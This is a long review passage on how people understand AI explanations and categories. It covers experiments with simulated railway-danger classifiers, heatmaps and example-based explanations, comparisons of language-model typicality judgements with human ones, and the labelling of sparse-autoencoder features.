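Müller and Klausing designed their railway experiment around irrelevant scenery. Fifty-nine people looked at pictures of trespassers, each with a verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous" from a simulated AI, and said whether the verdict was correct. As the explanation, participants then saw five more pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way to the original. They rated how well the AI had done on a scale from 0 to 100.

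When the person in the original picture is close to the rails, the AI has presumably used distance if everyone in the other five pictures is close too, and presumably ignored it if only two or three of them are. The experimenters varied distance, direction, action and background separately in this way. A good AI would keep the first three constant and let the background change.

The average rating was 60.1 when distance stayed the same and 48.5 when it varied. The corresponding averages were 58.4 and 50.2 for direction, 57.4 and 51.2 for action, and 55.0 and 53.6 for background, though the background difference could be due to chance. A constant background should have lowered the ratings, because it meant the AI was using the scenery. An instruction video had warned participants that the pictures could be too similar, and that such an AI might fail on other scenes.

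For 40 of the 59 people, ratings for constant and changing backgrounds differed by less than five points. Fourteen preferred a constant background and only five a changing one, so the average does not conceal a split between two groups with opposite preferences.

The background sometimes affected people's ratings, but in the wrong direction. When distance varied, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same, mainly when the person's action also stayed the same. An AI that ignores distance and responds to the background has learned a shortcut, but participants gave it credit for consistency. When all three relevant features stayed constant, the background made no difference to ratings, so participants did not penalize overfitting either.

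Müller and Klausing suspect that people judge whether the pictures show what matters for danger instead of answering the harder question of what the AI responds to. On this account, people ignore the scenery because it is irrelevant to danger. The ratings cannot confirm this, because people who overlooked the repeated background would give the same answer as people who saw it and didn't mind. Asking participants which features the AI had used would have distinguished the two groups.

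An earlier experiment with 33 people suggests that participants notice more than their ratings show. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) used five kinds of explanation, again with a simulated AI. The table shows each kind of explanation for a picture of someone walking on the tracks, with average ratings across all scenes.

| What the explanation's five pictures show | Average rating |
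|---|---|
| People walking on the tracks | 62.8 |
| People on the tracks, doing various things | 54.8 |
| People standing on the tracks | 56.6 |
| People walking, some on the tracks and some elsewhere | 39.9 |
| People in similar clothes, with no connection to the tracks | 31.9 |

Participants rated two AIs about equally. One grouped together people doing various things on the tracks, so it had apparently learned that being on the tracks is what counts. When shown a walking person, the other responded with five standing people, so it had apparently mistaken the action. Yet 94 per cent of the short labels participants wrote for the pictures with various actions mentioned where people were in relation to the tracks, the same share as for the most precise pictures. Participants could see what the pictures had in common but still didn't count the variety in the AI's favour. In explaining their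 ratings, some complained that the pictures were too imprecise, and nobody complained that they were too precise.

Müller thought that teaching people about overfitting might change this. The warning in the later experiment was a modest attempt at such teaching, but it did not make people prefer changing backgrounds.

Whether people agreed with the verdict affected their ratings even more than the explanation did. When the AI called a scene dangerous and participants agreed, they gave it an average of 44.3, even if the five pictures matched the original only in something like clothing. When they disagreed, they gave it 40.7 even with the most precise explanation. An officer who reacts in the same way will be least critical of a shortcut while it still gives the right answers and there is time to fix it.

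A preference for similar examples is especially a problem when a category depends on combinations of features. Under the three-out-of-four rule, a faithful display of the five dangerous scenes would leave out each feature once, which would show people that the category is polythetic. People who want the pictures to match would probably prefer five scenes of type 1111, which make every feature look compulsory. They might also prefer five scenes in which the person is close to the rails, which make closeness look like the rule.

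Both experiments used still pictures, an imaginary AI and people with no railway training. Train drivers use the surroundings to judge danger, although the later experiment's backgrounds all came from one testing facility and differed only superficially. In the earlier experiment, some of the pictures that generalized did so over the physical setting or the reason a person could not see the train, rather than over actions. Real faults would also be harder to spot than the ones in these experiments. For example, a classifier might respond to sunny weather or to the countryside, in which case no single background would repeat.

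### How people read a heatmap

The idea that people project their own beliefs onto an AI may explain why they miss irrelevant cues. Yang and colleagues turn it into a formula, in which a heatmap shifts people's expectations towards the label for which they would have drawn the most similar map. With x for the picture, m for the heatmap and c for a label:

P(c given m, x) = p(m given c, x) · P(c given x) / Σ p(m given c′, x) · P(c′ given x)

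p(m given c, x) = λ · exp(−λ · (1 − similarity))

P(c given x) is the person's expectation before seeing the map, and the sum covers all the available labels. The similarity term compares the AI's map with the person's own map for label c, and λ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps become less similar. The likelihood follows the same exponential curve that the generalized context model uses to convert distance into similarity.

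Suppose someone thinks the AI has a 70 per cent chance of calling a picture a toaster and a 30 per cent chance of calling it a quill. The heatmap has a similarity of 0.3 to the person's map for "toaster" and 0.8 to their map for "quill". If λ is 4, the heatmap is about 7.4 times as likely under "quill" as under "toaster", and the person's probability for "quill" rises from 30 to 76 per cent.

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues first asked 137 people to mark the regions of 89 photographs that mattered for a given label. Other people, 41 without heatmaps and 46 with them, then guessed which of two labels a real image classifier had chosen. The classifier had mislabelled 59 of the photographs. People without heatmaps picked the true label 73 per cent of the time, which suggests that they expected the AI to choose the label they would choose themselves.

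Heatmaps made people about 14 percentage points better at predicting the classifier's mistakes and about 3 points worse at predicting its correct decisions. The heatmap lowered people's accuracy for 33 of the 89 photographs. The theory reproduced this pattern without any information about which decisions were mistakes. Its predictions correlated strongly with people's answers across the photographs (0.86) and were more accurate than those of a version that used only people's initial expectations.

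Heatmaps improved people's predictions by 8 points on average, but that gain depends on a set of pictures in which two thirds of the classifier's decisions were wrong. If the same effects held for a classifier that was wrong 5 per cent of the time, heatmaps would make predictions about 2 points worse overall. They would help overall only if the error rate were above about 18 per cent. An overseer might still want heatmaps below that rate, since predicting a mistake usually matters more than predicting a correct decision.

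The formula also implies that a person could see evidence that an AI used a shortcut and learn nothing from it. Suppose the heatmap highlights the trees behind a trespasser. The officer would not have highlighted the trees for "dangerous" or for "safe", so the map is about equally unlike both of the officer's own maps. The two likelihoods then cancel out, and the officer still expects the AI to agree with them, just as they would without an explanation. Yang and colleagues did not test backgrounds separately, and their theory concerns predictions, not ratings.

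### Predicting what the classifier will do

People looking at photographs can use what they already know about the objects shown. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prevented this by showing 200 participants wavy lines on a graph, which a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each line contained either a peak or a valley that determined its class, among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap marked where to look, but not what to look for. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more lines without feedback.

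The experimenters varied the accuracy of the heatmaps by moving them sideways. With perfectly placed maps, people predicted 69 per cent of the answers correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the maps overlapped the decisive region by 85 per cent, people got 62.5 per cent right, a drop that could be due to chance. At 70 and 55 per cent overlap, they got 54 and 52.5 per cent right, and nobody predicted more than 15 of the 20 answers correctly.

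The lines had a defining feature, and the perfect heatmaps highlighted it, but only 23 of the 51 people who saw those maps correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers. So an accurate single-feature explanation is not always enough, even when a single feature defines the category. A sentence such as "the AI looks for a peak here" might have worked better, but the experiment compared only heatmaps and had no group without an explanation.

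Of the 23 good predictors, 12 named the rule afterwards, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Baer and colleagues point out that such patterns are hard to put into words. Similarly, people in the experiments with striped discs learned to classify well without being able to state the rule. An officer's inability to explain an alarm system is therefore poor evidence that the officer cannot predict it.

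The format of an explanation can also change how people think about the category. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 people to predict an AI's classifications of wines, forests or incomes from five attributes. One group saw no explanation, a second saw how important each attribute was, and a third also saw which label each attribute favoured. Everyone practised on ten cases per session and then answered new ones. Practising with either kind of explanation helped people predict later without one. When the explanation stayed on the screen, the third group did best, partly because adding up the scores they saw nearly gives the answer.

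In a preliminary study, 20 students had made similar predictions while thinking aloud. All those who saw directions added up the scores, as a prototype model does. When shown only importance, some students worked out the directions from earlier cases and then added. Others looked at the attributes with the highest scores and recalled earlier cases with similar values, as an exemplar model with narrow attention does. A few mistakenly looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the attributes' values.

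Bin Rawshan and colleagues then wrote a small computer model of each method, using the generalized context model for memory, and found which one best matched each person's answers. When importance scores were on the screen, 22 to 35 per cent of test sessions matched a method that ignores the explanation. When people who had practised with directions were tested without them, only 32 to 65 per cent of sessions still matched adding. In the rest, people seemed to rely on a few attributes that had looked informative. Each label is based on only 18 answers, so some are probably wrong. Still, displaying signed scores evidently encourages people to treat the category as a sum, at least while the scores are visible.

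Examples have had a smaller effect on prediction. In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), people predicted an image classifier's labels with or without seeing similar pictures, called nearest neighbours. They averaged 13.9 correct predictions with the neighbours and 13.4 without, a barely statistically significant difference. People who saw neighbours did better when more of the four had the label the classifier would choose. Neighbours are therefore more useful for typical cases than for cases near a boundary, where the officer most needs help.

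In 2022, Julien Colin and colleagues had people learn from heatmaps and then predict a classifier's output. According to Baer and colleagues, the study found no clear link between the maps' faithfulness and people's accuracy. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes similar experiments in which people predicted worse with uninformative maps than with no explanation. Later work with controlled heatmaps suggests one reason the 2022 study found no clear link. Small differences in faithfulness may not matter much, and below some level the maps may be useless. Colin's maps also differed in appearance and complexity, which could have hidden an effect.

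### Catching mistakes and wrong grounds

*HIVE* (2021) tested whether visual explanations help people recognize when a classifier is wrong, which is a different task from predicting its output. Nearly 1,000 people evaluated four kinds of explanation, including heatmaps and those from two networks that compare parts of a picture with stored parts. The explanations increased people's trust even in wrong predictions, and did not help them tell wrong predictions from right ones.

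*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the test was unfair to the networks that compare parts. The test hid the similarity scores and sorted the parts by category, although many of these networks don't sort them, so participants did not see the comparison as the network makes it. The test also relied on fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, and people use such scales very differently.

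In *EPIC* (2025), which tested a newer method, people could match two explanations to their categories better than chance, but they still had trouble identifying the model's wrong predictions. An explanation that makes sense of the label does little to help people spot these errors, because a wrong label can also come with a recognizable wing or beak.

Several studies gave people easier tasks. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 people saw examples of a part that a model had learned and looked for the same part among four regions of a new picture. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people matched a highlighted region with one of five explanations and described each one in words. People in *ProDG* (2026) rated how similar and coherent the displayed parts looked, and chose which of two explanations fitted a picture.

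People can use such explanations only if they recognize the parts, and they may not. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these methods, shows a network giving similarity scores of 0.96 or more to pairs of bird parts that may look quite different to a person. Recognizing the parts is also not enough. Most of what there is to learn about a polythetic category is how much each part counts and what the classifier will do when a part is hidden, and someone who can find the wing still does not know either of these things about it.

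The evidence on spurious cues is mixed. Müller and Klausing cite four earlier studies as evidence that concept images or similar explanations help people detect a classifier's biases, mostly when the bias involves a single feature that is easy to isolate, such as a watermark. But one of the four, a 2022 paper by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, is titled *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. Whether the correlation is already known matters because overseers can check for a cue, such as the scenery, only once they suspect it.

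Written explanations might help, since a sentence can name the scenery. *DEXTER* (2025) describes software that writes reports about an image classifier's biases. In its user study, 100 people read reports on classifiers trained with and without a gender bias, and rated how well each report reflected the bias or its absence. This tests whether a report is clear, but an overseer would also have to realize that the named feature is a problem, which the railway participants failed to do even after a warning.

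Researchers have tested people's ability to correct a classifier the least. Some networks first identify concepts that people can recognize and then derive the label from them, so a person can fix a wrong concept and get a new label. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby (2025) found no earlier study showing that such corrections help person and machine perform better together.

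### Liking an explanation and using it

Asking people whether an explanation helped them is much easier than testing them, but their answers can be badly wrong. After the experiment with wavy lines, 59 per cent of the people with perfect heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37 per cent of those with the worst maps, who had done little better than guess. Ratings and accuracy were weakly to moderately correlated when the maps were perfect, and mostly unrelated otherwise. Even with perfect maps, the ratings of people who predicted badly were almost no guide to their accuracy.

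*EUCA* (2021) summarizes a study of 1,150 people who played an online drawing game in which an AI guessed what they had drawn. Seeing similar drawings made players feel they understood the AI better and made it seem more capable. Seeing drawings from other categories for comparison did not always improve their opinion of the AI, because the comparisons exposed its limitations. A designer who chose explanation formats by popularity would tend to drop these comparisons, even though an overseer would want to know about the limitations they reveal.

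Trust also depends on the task. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment that compared rules with examples. People trusted examples more in a simplified proxy task, but trusted rules more when they made decisions with the AI's help. Both formats improved the decisions, and neither was clearly better, despite the differences in trust.

### Varying the category as well as the explanation

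If the right format depends on the structure of the category, experiments that use different categories should give different results about which format is best, and they do. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reports that one study found that short rules called anchors made people's predictions more precise, while a broader study found that LIME's weights helped more than rules. A large comparison found decision trees easier to interpret than a weighted sum. But these studies also differed in their tasks and displays, so the categories may not be the reason for the different results.

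Their own experiment comes closest to a proper test. A neural network classified wines as high or low quality, or mushrooms as edible or poisonous, from six attributes. The 340 participants saw neutral labels instead of these names. Some received a decision tree, which checks one attribute after another, others received a weight for each attribute, and a third group received a mixture. Each explanation matched the network's classifications in 90 per cent of cases. Another 300 people failed a comprehension test and did not take part, so the results describe people who could already read the displays.

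For mushrooms, people who could see the tree predicted 78.7 per cent of the network's answers, compared with 65.6 per cent for people who could see the weights. For wine, people who had learned the weights did better after the explanation was removed, predicting 72.3 per cent of the answers, compared with 63.9 per cent for people who had learned the tree. The researchers also asked people to change one attribute so that the network would reverse its decision. For wine, people succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time after learning the weights and 26.8 per cent after learning the tree. For mushrooms, there was no clear difference.

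Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that weights suit the wine data because its attributes contribute more independently, whereas the mushroom data has more complicated relationships. This fits the idea that an explanation should match the category's structure. However, the two advantages appeared under different conditions. The tree's advantage appeared while people could see it, and the weights' advantage in prediction appeared when people had to remember them. People with trees did markedly worse without them for both wine and mushrooms, which suggests that trees are hard to remember. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller, and the two data sets differed in subject matter and in the size of their numbers.

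None of the experiments described here varied both the structure of a category, with everything else held constant, and the format of the explanation. An experiment that did both would be the decisive test, and the sixteen railway scenes would be enough for it. One simulated system would raise the alarm whenever the person is close to the rails, and another would require three of the four signs. People learning about either system would receive a one-feature reason, signed scores for all four features, a set of similar scenes, or only the system's decisions. They would then predict the system's decisions for all sixteen scenes with no explanation in view.

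Anyone who believes "the person is close to the rails" will get all sixteen right for the first system and 11 right for the second. If scores or examples help more than the one-feature reason, but only with the second system, the structure of the category matters and designers should take it into account. If people given four scores remember only the largest, they will do no better than people given one reason, and the main obstacle will be how people use explanations. A third system that also responds to the background would show whether any of these formats helps people discover a cue that nobody told them to look for.

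## Graded categories in classifiers and language models

An explanation may fit the structure of a person's category but not that of a model's category with the same name. A safety officer and an image classifier can agree on whether to label most pictures "dangerous", even if the officer considers several signs and the classifier has learned to rely on one cue. Similarly, a language model's categories can have roughly the same boundaries as people's but different best examples.

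### How training combines cues

Training usually gives an image classifier polythetic categories. Any cue that accompanies a label more often than chance can reduce the classifier's errors, so training gives it some weight, even if many members of the category lack it. Suppose the railway trains a simple classifier that adds up the four signs of danger, as a prototype model does. The classifier labels only eight of the ten training scenes correctly if it uses any one sign, but all ten if it weights the four signs equally, so training that starts with one sign will add the others. A real image network does something similar with thousands of cues, such as edges, textures and colours, which it extracts from the pixels.

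The same process can produce a category that has practically one feature. If all five dangerous scenes come from one stretch of track and all five safe ones from another, the scenery is a defining feature of "dangerous" within the training set. After long training, a simple classifier of this kind tends towards the weights that separate the two categories by the widest margin. For these ten scenes, those weights make the scenery count as much as two signs. If a person then shows three signs of danger at the "safe" location, the total is exactly zero, and the scene could be classified either way.

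In a photograph, however, the scenery fills most of the picture, while a pair of headphones takes up a few pixels. If the scenery registers twice as strongly as a sign does, it counts as much as eight signs. There are only four, so the classifier never raises the alarm at the "safe" location, whatever the person does. Anyone inspecting its weights would still find all four signs counting towards danger, although they no longer change any decision.

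### Scores and typicality

A classifier's output is graded differently from people's typicality ratings, which put a robin above a penguin as an example of a bird. The network's final formula compares the evidence for one category with the evidence for the others on its list. With two categories, only the difference between their scores matters. If a clear photograph of a dog scores 8 for "dog" and 3 for "cat", and a vague sketch scores 2 and −3, the formula gives both 99.3 per cent for "dog", although people would consider the photograph a much better example. In Hampton's threshold model, membership levels off near 100 per cent while typicality keeps rising, and the classifier's output behaves more like membership.

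An ordinary example can also get a low score if the list contains many similar categories. Shane Mueller points out in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* that a popular set of 1,000 training categories includes more than 100 kinds of dog but no "dog". A network that divides its score for an ordinary mongrel evenly among five breeds gives none more than 20 per cent. If it settles on "Chesapeake Bay retriever" instead, the label suggests a precision that the system does not have. People normally prefer the middle level, "dog", and Mueller's laboratory found that labels at the wrong level were a major source of machine errors. Training on a hierarchy of categories did not solve the problem, because the system might label a noisy picture of a hammer "product" or "metal".

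Mueller also suspected that any human-like structure in classifiers comes from the people who chose their training categories. Because people already group robins and penguins under "bird", a network that reproduces their labels will also have typical and borderline birds. It could learn quite different categories just as easily. He expected classifiers to have more trouble with categories based on a theory, as when biologists class dolphins with mammals despite their shape.

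A recent comparison supports his emphasis on training data. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of AlexNet, an older image network, with a model of how similar people find pictures of 55 kinds of object. The version trained on a more natural selection of images correlated at 0.56 with the human model, and the version trained on a standard competition set correlated at 0.43. The gap was smaller when the objects appeared on a plain grey background (0.41 against 0.37). GPT-5-mini, a newer model that accepts text and pictures, gave its own similarity ratings for the natural pictures, which correlated at 0.69 with the human model. These figures measure agreement about similarity, from which both prototype and exemplar theories derive typicality, but not typicality itself.

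### Boundaries and typicality in word embeddings

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called an embedding. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, so researchers can measure which words a model places close together. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) did this for 1,049 items in 34 categories, using the ratings that Rosch, McCloskey and Glucksberg published in the 1970s. They tested more than 40 open models but left out closed ones such as GPT-5 and Claude, because outsiders cannot see their embeddings.

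To compare boundaries, Shani and colleagues used a standard program to sort the embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. They then scored how well the clusters matched those categories, where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The average was about 0.45 for static embeddings, the fixed numbers a model starts with before it processes any context. At each network's best layer, the average was about 0.55, and BERT, a small and much older model, reached 0.60. But their appendix lists static scores for individual models that range only from about 0 to 0.29, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.45. The models' category boundaries probably do broadly match people's, but it is unclear how closely.

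The researchers compared typicality by measuring how close each item's embedding was to that of its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and checking whether people had rated the closer items as better examples. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models. It was higher, between 0.32 and 0.44, for word2vec and GloVe, two older systems that give every word a single fixed embedding.

Shani and colleagues conclude that language models miss the prototype structure of human categories. Their main typicality result is doubtful evidence for this because it uses static embeddings, which the model has not yet processed. The software that prepares text for the Llama models also splits the average item into 2.2 pieces, so an item's "embedding" is often an average of the embeddings of its pieces. Correlations from deeper layers were also weak, but the researchers had chosen those layers because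 they produced the best clusters, and had put each word into the sentence "This is a…", which does not call for judging how good an example the item is.

People's typicality ratings differ between studies, so a perfect correlation would be an unfair target. *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (2023) compares Rosch's 1975 ratings with a set from 2005 and reports average correlations of 0.66 for young adults and 0.57 for older ones. In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), even an embedding derived from people's similarity judgements had a median correlation of only 0.55 with typicality. A correlation of 0.2 is still far below all of these.

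Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress categories more efficiently than people do, at the expense of nuance. They score a set of groups by adding two quantities, and a lower score is better. The first is how many bits of information an item's group provides about which item it is. For ten railway scenes in two groups of five, this is log₂ 10 − log₂ 5, or 1 bit. The second is the average squared distance between the items' embeddings and the centre of their group. The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories, but this is weak evidence that models lose nuance. The clustering program works by minimizing that squared distance, which gives it a large advantage over categories that people formed without reference to embeddings.

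Embeddings look more human-like when researchers compare items with each other instead of with a category's name. Ogg and colleagues found that similarities between GloVe embeddings correlated at 0.80 with people's ratings of how related two things were when both belonged to the same broad group, such as animals. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), researchers gave models 48 examples in the prompt and then extracted their representations. Comparing an item with a prototype of each category gave the right category about 91 per cent of the time. Prototypes can evidently work well with a language model's representations, although this test measured category membership and not typicality.

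### Asking for typicality directly

A model's answers may show a typicality gradient that its embeddings don't. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) measured the probability a model assigned to a category word, such as "bird", after different items. *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, by Gupta, Haarer and colleagues, reports that the 2021 study's best correlations with Rosch's ratings were about 0.40.

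Asking for ratings directly works better. In *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection*, ChatGPT's typicality ratings were about as stable over time as those of people tested a day apart. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of 0.60 to 0.64 between such ratings and human ratings.

Gupta and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate members of eight categories from 1 to 10 in five languages. They compared its ratings with how often people had named each item when listing members of the category. The average correlation was 0.74 in French, 0.69 in English, 0.46 in German, 0.44 in Spanish and 0.17 in Portuguese. The Portuguese lists came from children, which may explain the low Portuguese figure. The correlation was high for animals but generally low, and sometimes negative, for professions, vegetables and vehicles.

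Newer models also do well at rating how related two words are. In the study by Ogg and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.77. Both reached 0.86 for pairs within the same broad group, such as a cow and a goat, but only about 0.6 for pairs from different groups. Results from static embeddings suggested roughly the reverse, that models get the boundaries between categories right and the structure within them wrong. The comparison is loose because only eight people rated the words, and they judged relatedness, not typicality.

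No model reproduced the differences between individual people, even when the researchers had it play a person with a new name in each session. *The One-Word Census* (2026) found similar uniformity across 105 models asked to name a member of each of 96 categories. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of the total, including "hammer" at 95 per cent and "carrot" at 92 per cent. If models are as uniform about borderline cases, someone who asks several of them about bookends could mistake their agreement for proof that the case is clear.

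Agreement between models and people is weaker outside familiar objects. *Hey, guess what* (2026) tested whether models and people agree on which events are typical. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, only one of 28 combinations of model and prompt scored above 0.4 for both typical and atypical events. That combination, GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning, scored 0.43 for typical events and 0.51 for atypical ones.

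Models also have difficulty with narrower categories. Pedrotti and colleagues asked 365 Italian speakers and eight open models to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs or drinking glasses. At most a quarter of the kinds that came most readily to a model were also at the top of people's lists. Some of the kinds the models listed do not exist, such as a geranium with rosemary leaves. The researchers also tested whether models favoured the kind that came to people most readily over the one that came least readily. The best model did so 73 per cent of the time for things with few kinds and 61 per cent for things with many. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

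Given a list of kinds, the models chose the right everyday category out of 187 in 84 to 98 per cent of cases, but the right broad category out of 12, such as plants or furniture, in only 38 to 64 per cent. One reason is that a kind's name often includes its everyday category, as in *abete di Natale* (Christmas fir). But broad categories are also the ones for which Rosch and Mervis's students could list hardly any shared properties.

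### Rules that models state

A model can also describe a category in words, and its description may not match the category it was supposed to learn. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) described coloured shapes to language models and told them which ones were "wudsy". The models then labelled more shapes, as people had done in an earlier experiment. For rules that combine features with words such as "and", "or" and "not", GPT-4 labelled 98.7 per cent of the later shapes correctly, compared with 93.2 per cent for people.

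When GPT-4 also had to state the rule, its accuracy fell to 93.4 per cent. The stated rules matched 96.3 per cent of its own labels, but by the end only 15 of the 34 were equivalent to the correct rule. When the correct rule was "blue or small", GPT-4 gave one that covered only small triangles and rectangles.

GPT-4's labels closely matched its rules, but it stated each rule before it labelled the shapes, so it may have followed what it had just written. The drop in accuracy suggests that stating a rule changed some of the labels, much as having to explain made people slower to learn categories with exceptions. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may state better rules. But a rule that a model writes first and then follows is still poor evidence of how it would classify without one.

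### Typical features that become rigid

People expect airplanes to be fast, but not airplanes with broken engines. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) used 199 pairs of a category and a feature to test whether language models make such adjustments. They measured the probability that each of 12 open models assigned to a word such as "fast" after different sentence beginnings. The models had between 14 million and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

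| What a flexible model should do | How often the models did it |
|---|---|
| Keep "fast" about as likely after "Airplanes are" as after "Red airplanes are", or likelier | 71% in the smallest model, up to 96% in larger ones |
| Make "fast" likelier after "Airplanes with strong engines are" than after "Airplanes are" | 82% in the smallest model, about 50% in the largest |
| Make "fast" likelier after "Red airplanes are" than after "Airplanes with broken engines are" | 45–58% |
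| Make "fast" likelier after "Airplanes with broken engines are" than after "Slow airplanes are" | 10–24% |

Larger models are better at ignoring an irrelevant colour, but a broken engine makes little difference to them and a strong one no longer helps. Here they treat a typical feature almost like a defining one. People adjust much more readily. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, mention William Labov's finding that people may call the same vessel a cup, a bowl or a vase, depending on whether they imagine it holding soup or flowers. The low scores in the last row may be partly due to word association, since "slow" and "fast" often occur together.

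The way a training text describes a category affects how rigidly a model applies it. Mun and colleagues trained small models from scratch on simple stories with two invented categories added, "valins", who are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast. A model trained only on repetitions of the bare rule kept the feature in irrelevant contexts 90 per cent of the time, but a supporting context made the feature more likely only 3 per cent of the time. A model trained only on unexplained exceptions kept the feature 17 per cent of the time. A mixture of rules, examples, exceptions and contexts worked best, but even that model got only 51 per cent of all comparisons right. In the larger open models, most links between training text and flexibility were too weak to be reliable, so this evidence comes mainly from a very small network.

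### Whose category the explanation describes

Ilievski and colleagues argue that people and AI systems can work together effectively as long as the system's output fits human concepts, even if its process does not. This is reasonable when the output is a label, but an explanation also describes the process, so it can misdescribe the user's category, the system's category, or both.

Suppose the officer judges danger by the three-out-of-four rule, while the classifier has learned to rely on the scenery. The explanation "Three of the four danger signs are present" describes the officer's category correctly and matches the classifier's output on all ten training scenes, but it is wrong about how the classifier decides. The officer may not find this out until someone moves the camera and the scenery changes. "This looks like the track where the dangerous pictures came from" is right about how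 the classifier decides but absurd as an account of danger. The officer might reject it, although it is the explanation that reveals the fault. "The person is close to the rails" is wrong about both the officer's category and the classifier.

When people are asked whether an explanation makes sense, they can test it only against their own category. Testing it against the system's category requires changing the input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Here, changing the background behind the same person would be enough.

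It is harder to guess where a language model's categories will differ from its user's. In tests, language models agreed most closely with people about animals and other familiar things, but someone who uses one as a classifier is more likely to care whether a comment is abusive or a payment is fraudulent. The results for professions and everyday events, where the models agreed with people much less, are probably a better guide to such categories than the results for birds.

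## Labels for the internal features of language models

Researchers can test an explanation by changing an input and watching the output. If they can see a language model's activations, they can also look for internal features, which are patterns of activation treated as units of meaning, and give each a short label. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, quotes labels such as "references to salt in various contexts" and "legal case information and citations". If one feature were active whenever a model was deceiving someone, and at no other time, an overseer could detect deception by watching that feature alone. Expecting to find such a feature applies the single-feature assumption to the model's activations.

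### What a sparse autoencoder optimizes

Many single neurons are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things. This may be because a model represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction, a combination of many neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) looked for these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns many features and reconstructs the model's activations from only a few of them at a time. On automated measures, these features were easier to interpret than those found by other methods.

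Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, set out the usual calculation. In slightly simplified notation, x is the list of activations at one layer of the model, and a is the list of feature activations:

a = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Da + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ aᵢ

The first line determines how strongly each feature fires. The second reconstructs x by adding the features' directions in those proportions. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to reduce the loss, which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total firing. Without the penalty, a network with enough features could copy its input. A popular variant, Top-K, has no penalty and keeps only the k features with the highest scores.

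The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder does not reward features for matching human concepts. According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), the autoencoders that do best on sparsity and reconstruction therefore routinely mix several concepts in one feature.

### Labels from the strongest examples

A trained autoencoder produces thousands or millions of unnamed features. To name one, a program runs a large body of text through the model, collects passages that activate the feature, and asks another language model what they have in common. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes the ten passages with the strongest activations as the standard choice.

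To score a label, the second model uses only the label to predict which words of a new text will activate the feature. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations (*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced five scoring methods that require less computation, one of which scores the effects of intervening on a feature.

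In the railway example, the passages that activate an internal feature most strongly can leave out part of what it detects. Suppose a feature adds up the four digits of a scene and subtracts 2.5. It fires at 1.5 for 1111, at 0.5 for each scene with exactly three signs of danger, and not at all for the rest. The feature fits the polythetic category perfectly because it is a weighted sum, like a prototype.

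But the strongest examples are all of type 1111, so a sensible labeller would write "person close to the rails, facing them, walking and wearing headphones". The feature fires in every scene that fits this label, so the label's precision is 100 per cent. The label fits only one of the five combinations that activate the feature, so its recall is 20 per cent.

Real features can have a similar gradient. Grindrod examines one whose short human label is just "grow" and "grown". It fires most strongly on those words, especially when something literally gets bigger, but also fires weakly on "rise" and "expand". Another feature responds to first-person words and the passage of time, but its weakest activations seem almost random. A weak activation could therefore indicate an atypical member of a category or mean nothing. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) cautions that researchers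 do not yet understand activation strength well.

A labeller can at least look at weaker cases. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the labelling model up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the range of activations. In the railway example, this would include scenes such as 0111. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a filter that could undo this benefit, because a judge gives a feature the top mark for consistency only if nearly all the highlighted words express the same clear property. The filter removes muddled features, but can also remove features whose examples share only a family resemblance.

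### The interpretability illusion

The examples that most strongly activate a neuron had misled researchers before sparse autoencoders became popular. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, an older language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meanings of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described events, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

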